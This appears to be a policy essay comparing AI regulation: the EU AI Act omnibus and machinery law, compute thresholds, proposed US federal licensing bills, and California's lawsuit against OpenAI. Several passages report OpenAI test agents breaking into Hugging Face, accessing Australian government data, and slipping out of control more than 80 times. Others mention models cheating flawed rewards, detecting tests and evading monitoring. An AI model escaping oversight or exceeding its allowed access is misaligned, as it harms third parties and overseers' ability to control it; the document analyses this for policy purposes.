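The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy tests. Some of these systems are parts of products that already have their own safety laws. For instance, a vision system that a robot uses to detect people would have fallen under both the AI Act and machinery law.

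Manufacturers objected to the overlap. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry group, put the duplicated cost at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. Removing the overlap may save less than that, because the AI Act already let companies fit its checks into their existing procedures.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for other high-risk AI because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk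 AI in products other than machinery.

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for more than 18 months before manufacturers have to meet the new AI requirements. EUROGIP notes that robots sold in that period must still satisfy the general safety requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo's main objection is that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. For robots, however, the omnibus did more than delay the rules, since one law will replace two, but nobody can judge the result until the Commission has written the requirements.

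The new definition of a safety component may leave a more serious gap. The omnibus defines a safety function by what the provider intends it to do, and excludes AI meant only for automation or convenience. A vision system that stops the robot near people clearly has a safety function, but the general model that chooses cleaning products does not. That model could still count as a safety component, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. Even then, the AI is high-risk only if the law requires an independent assessment of the product, as the Machinery Regulation does for certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

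A manufacturer might therefore avoid the high-risk category by leaving all safety functions to conventional circuits. These circuits are a sensible protection against collisions because engineers can verify them, but they would not stop the robot from mixing bleach with ammonia. The manufacturer would still have a general duty to assess foreseeable hazards, but it could check its own compliance.

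### The human-level machine

The same machinery law would apply to the human-level machine's body. Its controller would also be a general-purpose AI model, and the AI Act sets separate duties for developers of such models. The omnibus did not delay these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their effects could spread widely through the economy or society. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models based on their abilities or reach. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

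Some of the machine's jobs would bring further duties from December 2027. Under the AI Act, for example, choosing between job applicants is a high-risk use, but keeping a firm's accounts is not. An accounting machine that began choosing between applicants would move into the high-risk category even if its software stayed the same.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

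Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a developer to get approval before training, testing or releasing a model. Neither clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, either. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Under California's law, a break-in that hurt nobody might not count as a critical incident. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

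Both laws also base their strictest duties partly on the amount of computation used in training. A whole brain emulation could have the abilities of a competent adult without any such training, because they would come from the scanned brain. Neither law protects a machine that might suffer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent US ban on artificial superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The ban would therefore also cover human-level machines, removing the need for most of these rules.

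### Regulating each use or the model itself

Machinery law regulates a product for a stated purpose. The best argument for regulating AI the same way is that harm depends on where a machine works and what people let it do. A hospital regulator knows which mistakes kill patients, but an AI regulator who examines a model on a server does not. Regulating uses also spares harmless ones, so a company that runs a general model to suggest recipes need not prove that the same model could safely control a crane. This approach fits both Dobbe's view that safety is a property of whole systems and the view of AI as a normal technology.

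Regulators could instead set rules for a model before anyone knows how people will use it. The strongest reason to do so is that some dangers exist before a model has any customers. Only the developer can change the training, examine the model's internal states or keep it off the internet during tests. One fault may also reach thousands of products, and checking the model once is cheaper than asking every robot maker to find it. Dobbe acknowledges that safety norms for new technologies have often taken decades to establish, which is too slow for models that change every few months.

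| Machine | Missed if the law regulates only uses | Missed if the law regulates only models |
|---|---|---|
| Packing arm | Very little | Nearly everything, because the arm has no general model |
| General-purpose robot | Combinations of tasks that nobody assessed, and faults shared by many robots | Weak brakes, a guest's allergy, bleach kept beside ammonia |
| Human-level machine | Attacks during testing, and acts outside its assigned job | An owner who gives it a bank password and no payment limit |

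Product law is based on the assumption that a company finishes a product, states its purpose and then sells it, and that the danger to the public starts with the sale. OpenAI's agents harmed another company without being for sale, so a law that applies only from the moment of sale would not cover that harm. Testing a new packing arm can also injure people, but they would be workers near the arm, whom workplace law protects. For laws that start at the sale, the agents therefore differ in kind from the arm, and this is already true of today's models.

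A general-purpose robot needs regulation of both its model and its installation. The model's developer should find faults that would appear in every robot that uses it, and whoever installs the robot should check the brakes, the room and the people in it. Licensing the model cannot replace the installer's check, just as certifying an engine does not make every aircraft that uses it safe.

### What compute thresholds miss

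Laws on models need some way to decide which ones to cover. The usual choice is compute, the number of calculations used in training. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas abilities become measurable only after training. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training with 10²⁶ on 10,000 chips takes:

*10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days*

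The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take the same chips 29 days.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so its definition would leave out most of that year's Claude models, including some that were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

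The law might still cover Anthropic, because training a single larger model can bring a developer under it. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. But the duties tied to a particular model would still not apply to capable models below the threshold.

The EU's rule is less vulnerable to this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. But a lower threshold only postpones the problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If lawmakers kept lowering the threshold to match, the rule would eventually cover many ordinary models too.

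Other single measures have similar faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure leaves out what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher index means greater ability.

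| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards teach models to cheat. Kaplan would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. These measures are harder to apply than a compute threshold. A threshold can still help in deciding which developers to examine first, as long as nobody treats a model below it as safe.

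Thresholds based on money have other gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a human-level machine in its first year on sale, because the machine would have no earnings from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

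### The federal proposals

U.S. federal oversight of AI is still largely voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies on measures such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

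| Proposal | Who tests the model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Blocks dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

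The MONITOR Act most resembles aviation licensing. In the US, the regulator must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly passengers in it. The manufacturer also needs permission for test flights, because a prototype can crash into a town. Requiring approval only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

The draft SAFE AI Act is closer to nuclear regulation. Government inspectors work at each American nuclear plant, and the operator needs permission before it raises a reactor's power above the licensed limit. The draft would similarly place evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the regulator limit the growth of capabilities, or what developers put into building new models, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this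 could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Licensing works in aviation and nuclear power because regulators know fairly well what evidence to ask for. They can examine metal fatigue, failure rates and coolant behaviour, and they have decades of accident reports. An AI regulator would have results from tests that the model might have detected as tests, and no agreed way to measure the model's goals. A licence would then certify that the developer had followed good practice, without establishing a failure rate. Licensing could still prevent careless mistakes, such as connecting a hacking exercise to the internet.

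A regulator would need less knowledge to enforce a limit on capability growth. It would have to prove only that the next model was too large a step beyond models that people already understood, not that it was dangerous. The limit would help preserve the gradual learning that Agar relies on. However, it would also delay useful models, and the regulator would still need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game.

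The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which is a weakness. As of December 4, the bill had one Republican backer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case will test whether ordinary law can deal with harm by AI agents without a new licensing system. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

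IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the state's complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. No court has ruled on either claim.

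The case is stronger on foreseeability. The agents' earlier use of message boards was one warning, and according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply may suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

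The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the attack's direct victim was one company, whereas a polluted river affects everyone who lives beside it. California has to persuade the court that the danger to other businesses and internet users was part of the harm.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalty would be:

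*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000*

That is less than many companies would spend over several years on a single factory robot cell and its safety assessment. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies could matter more.

Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The SAFE AI Act would settle part of the question of liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

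Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that a court can later measure and they can afford to compensate. It works well for the packing arm and could work for a human-level machine that empties one firm's bank account. It protects less well against a very large disaster. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full danger. An irreversible catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the case.

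### Whether international agreement is needed

The country where the packing arm is installed can regulate it without a treaty, because inspectors there can examine the arm and its accidents happen within a few metres of it. International standards make it easier to sell the same arm abroad, but a government could protect workers without them.

A general-purpose robot may depend on a model running in another country, and one bad update could affect robots in many places at once. National authorities would need to share fault reports quickly and know whom to contact at the developer. Ordinary cooperation on product recalls could probably handle this, since each country could also ban the robots until the fault was fixed.

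Human-level software can harm people in countries that have no authority over its developer. California alleges in a complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Good American regulation could have protected Australians in that case because OpenAI is American, but it would not protect them from a developer in a country with weak rules or from someone running a stolen copy.

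Companies and countries agree most easily to share information when doing so puts them at little disadvantage. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competitors could share risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. A limit on how fast capabilities grow is harder to agree on. A country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals and might still face the danger if one of them built the machine first, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

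In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, let independent auditors check the figures, and then move computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds more capable AI, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough by itself, and would use the year to set up a more durable system, possibly including an international agreement.

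Kaplan's disclosure makes such an agreement harder to verify, because training a capable model may need fewer chips than many plans assumed, and smaller data centres are easier to hide from inspectors. backslashN points out that one such plan would let developers publish better training methods, assuming that inspectors monitor every computer cluster large enough to use them. If some unmonitored clusters are also large enough, publishing the methods would help anyone trying to evade the agreement.

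Whether a treaty is needed depends more on what people let a machine do and how easily it spreads than on whether it has human-level intelligence. National law could be enough for a single human-level machine that keeps accounts and can make payments only up to a limit set by a bank. But if developers anywhere could run thousands of copies with wide access to computer networks, strict rules in one country would not protect its people from the least careful developer in another.
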